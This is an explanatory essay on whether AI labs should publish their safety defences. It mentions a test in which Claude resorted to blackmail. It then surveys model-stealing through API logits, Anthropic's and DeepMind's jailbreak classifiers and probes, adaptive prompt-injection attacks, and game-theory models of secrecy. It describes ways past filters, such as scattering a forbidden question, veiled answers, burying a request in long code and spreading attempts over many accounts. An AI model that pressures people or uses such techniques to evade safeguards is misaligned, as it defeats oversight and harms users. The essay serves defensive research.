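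Publication helps this attacker if the lab described a method that survives the weekly changes, because p then stays at 0.01 and a year of jailbreaks triggers only about 260 flags. A published threshold or set of weights is of little use once the lab has replaced it. A lab that changes its defences often can therefore publish old operating details with little risk, provided that the new version behaves differently.

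The example leaves out the lab's other customers. Suppose its monitoring also flags one harmless request in 500. If the lab closed accounts at the first flag, it would ban about 40 per cent of innocent customers who sent 250 requests. It would probably have to tolerate several flags per account, and an attacker could exploit this by spreading 1,000 attempts over 100 accounts. Each account would then average half a flag, the same as an innocent customer's. The lab would need something other than flag counts to tell that the accounts belonged together.

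The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. But attackers improve gradually and copy one another, and a lab rarely knows p or d precisely, so the example is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how long a particular defence will last.

### Stealing part of a production model

Attackers may also want to learn about the model itself, such as its size and design, which OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) investigated how much of this information they could recover from the replies of a model behind an API. Most of the 14 researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one was at OpenAI.

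The weakness was in the last step of a language model's calculation. The model represents the text so far as a list of h numbers, where h is called its width. It multiplies this list by a large table of weights, W, to produce a score for each of the l word pieces that could come next:

scores = W × (list of h numbers).

In one family of models, the model computed 32,000 scores from a list of only about 4,000 to 8,000 numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. However many prompts someone tries, the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers in the list. With enough scores, an outsider can count those ways to find the width, which is often a clue to the size of the whole model. The outsider can also recover the matrix that turns the list into scores, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. No commercial API that the researchers knew of showed customers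 all the scores, but some revealed enough to reconstruct them.

The researchers recovered the whole final table of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer and more widely used model, for about $200. They estimated that extracting its final table would cost about $2,000 but did not do so, to protect OpenAI's weights.

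This was only a small part of each model. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method to other layers, and thought that learning this one had no immediate practical consequences. But nobody had previously extracted precise information of this kind from a large commercial language model. The companies had made it possible by offering two features that looked harmless. One let customers make chosen words more or less likely, and the other showed them the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

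The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting the weights, confirmed the results with the company, and then deleted the data. They told every company they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, along with several others whose services might be open to a variant of it. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper appeared. The paper described the method, its cost and possible defences. It also gave the widths of the models that OpenAI had retired, but the researchers withheld GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at OpenAI's request.

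In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) described the same weakness, which they had found independently, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096 and put the cost of such an attack at under $1,000. Carlini and colleagues cited this discovery as a reason to publish, since malicious people could probably find the flaw too. OpenAI's request did no obvious harm, but it protected the width only until another team estimated it.

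The model-stealing paper came out after OpenAI and Google had already blocked the attack or made it more expensive. That order is much safer than what often happens with ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way, and found that full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more targets.

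The fixes had drawbacks. Researchers and customers had legitimate uses for the feature that made words more or less likely, so removing it would have broken some of their work. A company could instead forbid customers to use both features together, but this would only make the attack about ten times more expensive. Limiting suspicious queries is also difficult. The limit cannot depend on the model's width, or attackers could work out the width by finding the limit. To catch someone who uses many accounts, the company would have to examine all its customers' queries together, which would reduce their privacy.

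One proposed defence is to pad the final layer so that the model appears wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues made a GPT-2 model with a width of 768 look as if it had a width of 1,024. Padding can fool even attackers who know about the method, if they do not know which models use it. The researchers described this and the other defences but did not specify which ones OpenAI and Google had chosen. Other developers could therefore learn the methods, while attackers had to find out for themselves what each company had done. In this case at least, other developers seem to have lost very little when the methods were published without those details.

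A jailbreak would be harder to handle in this way. The stolen layer leaked through particular features that a company could restrict, but a jailbreak works through the ordinary requests that customers pay to send, so a lab might have no complete fix ready before the researchers publish. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports a related leak, in which the scores available through real APIs can still reveal details of a user's input that the model was not asked about. The changes that OpenAI and Google made in 2024 to protect their models' weights were not designed to prevent this.

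## 2025 and early 2026: labs restrict publication but still publish some defences

Most of the researchers who extracted part of OpenAI's production models in 2024 worked at Google DeepMind, which let them publish the method. By spring 2025, some DeepMind scientists were complaining that research had become much harder to publish. Labs had been withholding details of how they built their models since at least the GPT-4 report of 2023. Now they were also keeping some safety and security research internal, although Anthropic and DeepMind later described several of their own defences in detail.

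### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One of them could not picture DeepMind releasing the transformer research to everyone today, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all large language models, including those of Google's competitors, are based on it.

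Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back both work that made Google's models look weak and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

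The embargo seems better suited to protecting Google's commercial position than to protecting users. Six months is a long wait for a rival that wants to copy a technique, but a delay protects a defence from attackers only if the company has replaced it by the time the paper appears. A lab mainly worried about attackers would have more reason to publish the method and permanently withhold a few details.

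Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on the model-stealing paper, left DeepMind for Anthropic a month before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that the only way to publish had been to force them through "regardless of what the rules say". He believed that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that papers should state results plainly, without the gloss of a press release or the hedging of a legal document. He thought DeepMind's leaders shared neither belief.

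Carlini did not make his specific complaints public, so outsiders cannot tell which papers DeepMind had obstructed or why. Because he is best known for breaking defences, his account is better evidence of how DeepMind treated research on flaws than of how it treated research on safeguards.

As far as Carlini could tell, Anthropic did not disclose how it trained its best models and designed its products, but published safety research because it did not think safety should be a competitive advantage. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers. But he admitted he had received some special treatment, and did not know whether another employee would get the same assurances.

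DeepMind's publication rules may have made it harder to hire and keep staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports hiring figures from the company Zeki Data. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 only about two. A quarter of those who left in the final year of that period went to Anthropic. Zeki's founder pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including rivals' pay, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. The figures fit the old argument that secretive companies find it harder to hire researchers, but they don't show how much the rules contributed.

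### OpenAI and Anthropic

Accounts differ on how much of its safety work OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, the use of models to help make biological weapons, and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). He wrote that OpenAI did not publish most of this work and should do more to get it out.

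An OpenAI researcher replied that the company published most of its research on risks to human survival, and that the unpublished work was usually on practical risks. The researcher had never met resistance to publishing, but thought that OpenAI rewarded people more for putting work into a product than for writing a paper about it. Another person with experience of OpenAI had met resistance on several projects. A former policy researcher said that approval took more steps than it used to, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Filters against misuse mostly address practical risks, so even the first researcher's more favourable account suggests that OpenAI leaves many of its defences unpublished.

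Cakar, the student who wrote up Carlini's Harvard lecture, noted that OpenAI also keeps a private version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. As Cakar understood it, OpenAI did not want users to see the underlying reasoning and use it to argue a model out of its rules. Cakar used this to illustrate a complaint by Boaz Barak, the professor who ran the course, that many people in AI had not yet learned that security by obscurity does not work.

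Anthropic staff described a case-by-case approach. In late 2023, one said the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. In 2025, a senior Anthropic researcher said staff were largely free to publish but weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. These were private remarks by individual employees, as were several of the accounts of OpenAI. Neither company has published figures on how much research it holds back.

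### "Safety hoarding" and other reasons for silence

The researcher who collected many of these accounts in 2025 worried about "safety hoarding", their term for a lab delaying or withholding important safety research for commercial reasons. Business customers want safe and reliable models, so a lab that finds a way to make its models behave better may prefer to keep the method to itself. Other labs then spend time and money rediscovering it, or build more powerful models without it.

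One objection was that customers would not pay much for protection against a catastrophe. A company that buys from a safer lab gets the full benefit of a more reliable product, but only a tiny share of any reduction in the risk to humanity, so a lab would gain little by keeping secret the techniques that only prevent catastrophes. The researcher replied that the same technique often makes a product more reliable and also reduces the risk of catastrophe. For example, a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own purposes costs the customer money and is also a warning sign of something worse.

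The researcher was confident that the labs kept some safety research to themselves, but much less confident about why. Most of it probably went unpublished because the labs lacked time or the results were too small to be worth a paper. The researcher also excluded jailbreaks and weaknesses in safeguards from the argument, because publishing those could help attackers, so the argument applies more clearly to a technique for making a model honest than to a filter against malicious users.

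A lab's motive affects what it withholds. If the lab that built Heron, the invented classifier, is worried about attackers, it will keep the threshold secret but can show it to an auditor. If it wants to stay ahead of competitors, it will hide whatever makes Heron unusually accurate or cheap to run. If it fears bad press, it may hide embarrassing failures even after fixing them. If its engineers are just busy, they will leave out small improvements they would happily explain if asked.

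A lab can have several motives for a single omission. Heron stops fewer attacks in Welsh than in English, and leaving this out of the paper would both keep a useful hint from attackers and spare the lab an awkward headline. Labs have reason to fear such headlines. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, many news articles treated this as a scandal about Claude, and some readers thought the press was punishing Anthropic for its openness.

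### Constitutional Classifiers: from written rules to a filter

Anthropic had by then published one of its main defences. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described how to turn a list of written rules into a filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list both harmful and harmless kinds of content. The harmless list is important because a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

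A language model then writes questions that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic uses a version of its model that it has not trained to refuse, and removes any remaining refusals. To add variety, it translates and rephrases the examples and disguises some of them with known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones. It adds ordinary harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers learn what most conversations look like.

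Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on this material. The output classifier has the harder job, because it must judge an unfinished answer. After each word piece t, it gives a score s_t, its estimate of the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. The system stops the answer the first time a score passes the threshold, so the highest score so far is what counts in practice. But if Anthropic trained the classifier only on the highest score, each example would teach it about a single position in the text, and training could become unstable. It therefore used a mixture,

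(1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t),

and raised ω steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. A rival's engineers might need weeks to discover a trick like this, whereas it is hard to see how an attacker could use it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype defence, and about 183 took an active part. It described the system's architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausibly between 3,242 and 7,417). No jailbreak in their 113 reports produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would have given. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is far too much for a real product.

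Anthropic then built a more practical version, using a different constitution that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, the protected model blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, although they blocked harmless chemistry questions at a higher rate. They added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

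The paper's two most impressive results come from different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers but refused nearly half of its users' requests. The other system rarely refused harmless requests but had been tested only against automated attacks.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much imperfect protection is worth against someone who needs help with a long project. They assumed that an attacker completes each step with a probability of 95 per cent after a fully detailed answer, and 50 per cent after one with half the detail. Going by their most successful tester, they supposed that the classifiers let through full detail 60 per cent of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

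0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

For a project with ten steps, the attacker's chance of success falls from about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) to about 7 per cent (0.77¹⁰). The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot recover from a mistake by asking another question. A real attacker could, so the true reduction would probably be smaller.

### Anthropic's cheaper successor

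A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described two kinds of attack that got past the first design. In one, the attacker scattered a forbidden question through a harmless-looking text so the input classifier did not recognise it. In the other, the attacker got the model to answer in veiled language that the output classifier could not interpret without the question. These disguises usually also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions in normal use, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent under two such attacks.

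Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. A vulnerability counted as serious if one attack worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions. But the exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run, so Anthropic looked for ways to use it on less of the traffic.

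The approach that needed the least computation was to screen with an activation probe first. A simple probe multiplies each of the model's internal signals by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model has already computed these signals to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe for an open Google model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word piece, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

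Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. Anthropic averaged the probe's scores over 16 word pieces, so that a single odd word would not trigger it. It also gave the most weight to the places where the probe rated harm most likely. Suppose two conversations begin with the same innocent question about fertiliser, and only one goes on to ask about explosives. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give the opening a higher harm score, because it appears in a harmful conversation as well as a harmless one. With the new weighting, the probe can treat the opening as harmless and flag the conversation only when it moves on to explosives.

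In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe and the classifier work better together than alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic compared the main versions as follows.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused |
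|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. According to a footnote, outside experts using substantial effort and automated tools found universal jailbreaks in the version with two exchange classifiers. No tester found a universal jailbreak in the final system in about 1,700 hours.

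### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

DeepMind published a similar design the same month. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because they look much like requests from programmers who want to protect their own systems. The probes check only what users send, not the model's answers.

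They concentrated on very long inputs. Gemini can read about a million word pieces at once, and an attacker can bury a short malicious request in a huge amount of ordinary computer code. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole input. Suppose that 900,000 word pieces include a malicious request of 100, that the request scores +5 per word piece and everything else scores −1, and that the probe raises an alarm above 0. The average is

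(100 × 5 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999,

so the probe notices nothing. In DeepMind's tests, a probe of this kind missed 99 per cent of attacks in long inputs.

A probe can use the highest score in a text instead of the average, but long harmless texts are then more likely to be flagged because they contain more scores that could be high by chance. One such design flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless inputs. Kramár and colleagues chose another design for further tests, which takes a weighted average of the scores in each run of ten word pieces and uses the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of attacks in long inputs and flagged 1.2 per cent of the long harmless inputs. They had trained it only on short texts, which mattered because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

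Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they had instructed to act as a classifier. The system uses the probe's classification if the probe's score is very low or very high, and otherwise sends the request to Flash. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, passes on everything that scores above its threshold, including the requests it rates as most likely to be harmful. DeepMind's system made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone when it sent 8 per cent of requests to Flash, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers also found that such a combination could outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

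The probes did much worse against disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote malicious requests as stories, the chosen probe missed 42 per cent of them and Flash missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues acknowledged that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They expected the probes to work alongside other measures, such as action against individual accounts.

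These results are not flattering to Google, whose engineers used the findings when they put probes into Gemini. DeepMind still let the paper be published, nine months after scientists had accused the company of holding back unflattering work. The accusation may be true of other papers, but DeepMind evidently had no general ban on admitting weaknesses.

### What the papers disclosed and what rivals could use

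| Paper | Disclosed | Left out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | How to train the classifiers, the full rules on chemical weapons, test results, practical tips | Some details of the method, the classifiers' weights | To keep the system secure |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, January 2026 | The order of the checks, the share of traffic passed on, the formula for combining scores, results for four systems | Thresholds, weights, training data | None |
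| Kramár and colleagues, January 2026 | Several probe designs, error rates for each type of attack, further tests on open models and data | Thresholds and weights of the probes in Gemini, and which design Google put into service | None in the main text |

All three papers explain the method but leave out most operating details. The only operating details published are in Anthropic's second paper, which gives the exact formula for combining the two scores. An attacker would find the formula hard to use without the scores themselves.

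The missing details would have been of limited use to rivals. A probe's weights apply to the internal signals of one particular model, so another lab would have to train its own, and a threshold that suits one classifier may be wrong for another. Rivals could reuse the training methods, the lists of rules and the practical advice. Sharma and colleagues included a page of tips for building such classifiers, such as a warning that training on poor-quality jailbreaks can make a classifier worse.

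There is good evidence that the labs learned from one another's publications. DeepMind tested a type of probe that Anthropic had described in 2025, and found that it caught 98 per cent of attacks in long inputs but flagged 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. DeepMind's preferred design adapted a probe from another paper published that year. Anthropic compared its system with one that OpenAI had outlined in the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's system first uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject such as biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts.

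Anthropic also published the part of its work with the most obvious commercial value, a filter that costs a thirtieth as much to run and so saves money on every request. A lab hoarding safety research for profit would have had good reason to keep the filter secret. This is some evidence against the hoarding argument, at least for Anthropic, but outsiders can see only the papers a lab releases, and Anthropic may have unpublished methods that it considers more valuable.

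Attackers could read the papers too. The most useful information for them is probably DeepMind's breakdown of errors, which shows that its probes miss far more attacks disguised as stories than attacks buried in long inputs. Researchers who want to improve the probes need the same figures. Anthropic's testers knew the architecture of its first system and still failed to find a universal jailbreak, which suggests that a published design can remain hard to break. But Anthropic had no comparison group without this knowledge, so it could not measure how much the knowledge helped.

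## 2025 and 2026: tests of whether hiding a defence protects a model

Measuring how much attackers gain from knowing about a defence requires testing informed and uninformed attackers against the same defence. Anthropic's test of its first classifiers did not include this comparison. Researchers have come closest to it with image classifiers, where they can run one attack against dozens of models and count the mistakes.

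### Guessing whether a model is defended

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines how much an attacker gains from knowing that a model has a defence, but not which one. The attacker makes adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier. Because the attacker cannot see inside the classifier or send it test pictures, they have to practise on another model trained on the same kind of pictures, either an ordinary model or one with a defence against altered pictures.

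The researchers collected nine published attacks and 181 models. They used 18 for practice and the other 163 as targets. Some models sorted the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10 into ten categories, and others sorted the photographs in ImageNet into 1,000. This table gives the share of pictures that the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Pictures | Target | No attack | Attacker practised on an undefended model | Attacker practised on a defended model | Gain from guessing right |
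|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 28.21% | 49.20 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 19.43% | 4.61 points |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 32.38% | 25.05 points |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 31.75% | 1.71 points |

The attacker always did better on average when it guessed the defence correctly. The reported gains are conservative, because the researchers tried three defended practice models and used the smallest gain in each case.

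The two large gains from guessing right were against undefended targets. An attacker who wrongly assumed that an ordinary CIFAR-10 model had a defence caused mistakes on 28 per cent of pictures instead of 77. Silence is therefore most valuable to a company that has no defence and wants attackers to think it has one. When the target had a defence, guessing right added less than five points to the error rate. On CIFAR-10 that was still a large relative increase, because the attack raised the error rate by about 7 points above normal after a right guess and 2.5 after a wrong one.

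Fenaux and colleagues also tried ten practice models, from weakly to strongly defended, and found no consistent link between how strongly a practice model was defended and how well the attack worked. They did not test whether an attacker who knew the target's exact design would have done even better.

### What an announcement costs the defender

Fenaux and colleagues then used game theory to estimate how much disclosure hurts the defender. The attacker wants a high error rate and the defender wants a low one. If the defender keeps its choice secret, the two sides in effect choose at the same time. If it announces its choice, the attacker can respond to it, which makes this a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game. The error rates for an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet were as follows.

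| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker practises on an undefended model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attacker practises on a defended model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker will practise on a defended model too, and the error rate will be 36.41 per cent. The defender could then lower the rate slightly, to 34.84 per cent, by dropping the defence. But the attacker would respond by practising on an undefended model, which would raise the rate to 58.16 per cent, and the defender would bring the defence back. Since neither side can settle on one choice, each does best to choose at random, with odds the other can't exploit.

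Let q be the probability that the defender leaves the model undefended. The attacker gains nothing from either practice model over the other when

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q),

so q = 6.40/29.72, or about 21.5 per cent. A similar calculation shows that the attacker should practise on an undefended model about 5 per cent of the time. The expected error rate is then 36.07 per cent.

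A defender that has to announce its choice will choose the defended model, because the alternative has an error rate of 58.16 per cent. The attacker then practises against the defended model and gets an error rate of 36.41 per cent. Announcing the choice raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or 17 more mistakes on the 5,000 test pictures.

Even this small loss comes only from revealing which model is in use. The defender could publish the odds of using each model without losing anything, because at those odds the attacker gets 36.07 per cent with either practice model. Only the random choice itself has to stay secret, like a cipher key. Fenaux and colleagues did not consider this case because their leader has to announce a definite choice.

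A defender may leave a model undefended because the defences make classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, the defended models got 28.34 per cent of these pictures wrong, compared with 24.22 per cent for the undefended ones. If the defender cared only about the mistakes that this attack adds, it would always use the defence and would lose nothing by announcing it.

Across all nine attacks and both image sets, disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack for the situation, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that concealing whether a model has a defence benefits the defender. They suspect that a concealed mixture of several defences would help more, but did not test one.

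### From pictures to chatbots

Unlike the defender in this game, a lab that serves a language model could hardly hide the existence of a defence, because users can send the model requests and see what it refuses. Fenaux and colleagues left out attackers who can query the target, partly because a company can limit the number of queries, although attackers can use several accounts to get around this. The attackers in the study also practised on models trained on the same public pictures as the targets, whereas few outsiders have anything like a lab's training data.

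The most important difference is that the study tested revealing only that a defence exists, while labs are deciding whether to publish methods and operating details, which could help an attacker much more. The study therefore shows that a very small disclosure can do a little harm, but not how much harm a detailed paper would do.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models under conditions closer to those faced by someone attacking a service. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a hotel review. The targets were agents, models that can use tools to send messages or make payments. The simulated attacker did not know whether an agent had a defence, or which one, and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. Another AI model used those results to write the next attempt.

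Five of the defences had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the five did worse against the attacker that could adapt. One of them, a classifier called PIGuard, had blocked every fixed attack but let through 28 per cent of the new ones. The attacker had evidently not needed to know the defence to find a way past it.

The attacker in this test already knew the broad families of defences from public research, and roughly what each family tends to react to. Ma and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with an attacker who knew nothing, or with one who knew exactly which defence was running, so their results cannot show how many attacks secrecy prevented. A lab would also probably investigate an account that made repeated failed attempts.

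Attackers who do know the design still defeat most published defences, as they did in the tests of 2017 to 2020. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Outsiders cannot test unpublished defences in the same way, so this result does not show that those are better. There is also some evidence that labs are making progress. Xander Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had broken every model it tried, but needed over seven hours to break one of them, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

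### False confidence and missing helpers

Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can slow an attacker, but give two reasons not to rely on it. A company may trust a hidden design too much, and it loses the help of outsiders who would have found its mistakes. In computer security, companies get this help by inviting people to look for flaws, acting on their findings, and letting them publish those findings so that other designers can learn from them.

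One of their examples is the attempt to make personal data anonymous. Organisations used to remove people's names from records such as film-viewing histories and then publish the rest. Some experts doubted that this was safe, but organisations took the risk more seriously only after researchers had identified people in the published data. Other anonymisation techniques failed too, and the field gradually accepted that perfect anonymity might be impossible. Outside scrutiny taught organisations not to publish data as if it were perfectly anonymous. A lab that hides its filters may similarly take longer to learn the limits that all filters of that kind share.

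Hall and colleagues also want AI developers to state precisely what their systems do not protect against, as security engineers do. The developer of Heron, the invented classifier, might state that it does not detect a harmful project spread over several accounts. A business customer could then add its own checks, but an attacker would also learn where to look. Hall and colleagues recognise a related problem with AI, for which they know of no good parallel in computer security. People who know which measure a system uses to make decisions can aim for a good score without doing what the measure was meant to encourage, which makes the system less useful. Hall and colleagues' principles do not require a company to publish every detail.

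Boaz Barak's complaint that many people in AI have not yet learned the lesson about security by obscurity rests on the same history. Cakar records that the failures Barak listed for the class included master keys for luggage locks and a voting machine, along with the kinds of phone and DVD secrets that NIST cites. Outsiders could obtain and study all these products, so the list is weaker evidence against keeping Heron's threshold secret.

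Hall and colleagues relied on the experience of security engineers and did not measure how often secrecy had helped or hurt. Sunoo Park, one of the three, later tried to strengthen the argument. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) acknowledge that the field had little theory or data to support its long-standing belief about secrecy. They model the search for flaws as a game with two kinds of searchers. Well-meaning searchers report a flaw so that the company can fix it, while malicious ones exploit or sell it. The malicious ones usually have more to gain, because a flaw can be worth far more to a criminal than the reward a company pays for reporting it.

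Hiding a design makes searching it for flaws more expensive, which discourages the people with the least to gain. Suppose nine researchers and one criminal, all equally skilled, are deciding whether to look for a flaw in Heron. A flaw is worth $2,000 to a researcher and $50,000 to the criminal. If the design is public and searching costs nothing, all ten will search, and a researcher will find the flaw first nine times out of ten.

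If hiding the design makes each search cost $1,500 in time and equipment, the criminal will still search even with only a one-in-ten chance of being first, because that chance is worth $5,000. Even a researcher whose only rival is the criminal has a one-in-two chance worth $1,000, which is less than the search costs, so no researcher will search and only the criminal will be looking.

Secrecy does work in this example if it raises the cost of a search above $50,000, because then the criminal gives up too. Park and Park's simplest model has a similar exception, when examining a closed system costs too much even for malicious searchers. The lab could also keep the design secret and pay more for reports. If a flaw were worth $20,000 to a researcher, a one-in-ten chance would be worth $2,000, and all nine researchers would search again. Park and Park count such payments, and promises not to sue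 researchers, as part of a system's openness, so a lab can be fairly open in their sense without publishing its thresholds.

The result requires enough searchers that somebody is likely to examine even the closed system, but a handful is enough. If five people examine a system on average, the chance that nobody does is under 1 per cent. Examining an open system must also cost nothing for at least some well-meaning searchers. The model leaves out testers employed by the company, although a lab's own staff may find most of the flaws in its classifiers. It also ends when somebody finds a flaw. It assumes that a report will help to get the flaw fixed, which is more realistic for ordinary software than for jailbreaks.

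Park and Park expect AI tools to strengthen their conclusion. More people will be able to look for flaws, and developers who cannot keep up with the reports may leave more flaws unfixed, which would discourage well-meaning searchers. But AI might also make hidden systems easier to examine, which in their model would bring some of those searchers back.

### Comparing defences that keep changing

Secrecy also makes it harder for researchers to learn which defences work. Labs update their models without announcing it, and often patch a jailbreak soon after somebody reports it. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that this makes meaningful comparisons "nearly impossible".

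Suppose a university group adds a new defence to a commercial model in March and finds that it stops 90 of 100 known jailbreaks. In June, another group tests a different defence on the same model and finds that it stops 95. The second defence may be better, or the lab may have blocked five more of the jailbreaks itself in April. If the lab does not say what it has changed, neither group can tell. They also cannot repeat the first test, because the March version is no longer available.

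Hiding a defence's design can also make it look better than it is. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence that uses the same model to decide what to block will get a perfect score by definition, because it blocks every answer the judge considers harmful and the judge misses the same harmful answers that the defence does. Readers can spot this problem only if they know how the defence works.

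Rando and colleagues agree that the patches protect users, and that complicated, partly hidden systems of defences have had clear benefits. They worry that these benefits come with a loss of understanding. A model may resist most ordinary attempts at misuse but remain vulnerable to a rare attack, and rare attacks matter more as models become more capable.

A lab could solve much of this problem without revealing how its defences work. It could give every version of the system a public label, announce when the version changes, and let approved researchers use old versions for a while. Attackers would learn when to try again, but not what the lab had changed. These measures would cost the lab money, and might embarrass it if an old version proved safer than its replacement.

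### How long a secret lasts

The value of keeping a defence secret depends partly on how soon outsiders learn about it anyway, for example by probing the service. If a hypothetical attacker works out a defence after 500 failures, the benefit of secrecy was only those 500 failures and whatever the lab learned from watching them.

AI can now do much of this probing. The attacker in the *AutoDojo* test needed no human to write each attempt. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can invent new attack methods against models whose internals they can inspect, and recommends such automated attacks as the minimum test for any defence. Automated probing shortens the time a defence stays secret, particularly if a lab does not limit how fast each user can send requests. But the lab can use the same tools to find weaknesses first, and does not have to hide its attempts.

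Employees who change jobs, as Carlini did when he left DeepMind for Anthropic, also remember which approaches worked and which failed, even if they leave every file behind. This knowledge mostly goes to rival labs and seldom to criminals, so job changes shorten a lab's commercial advantage more than they weaken its protection against attackers.

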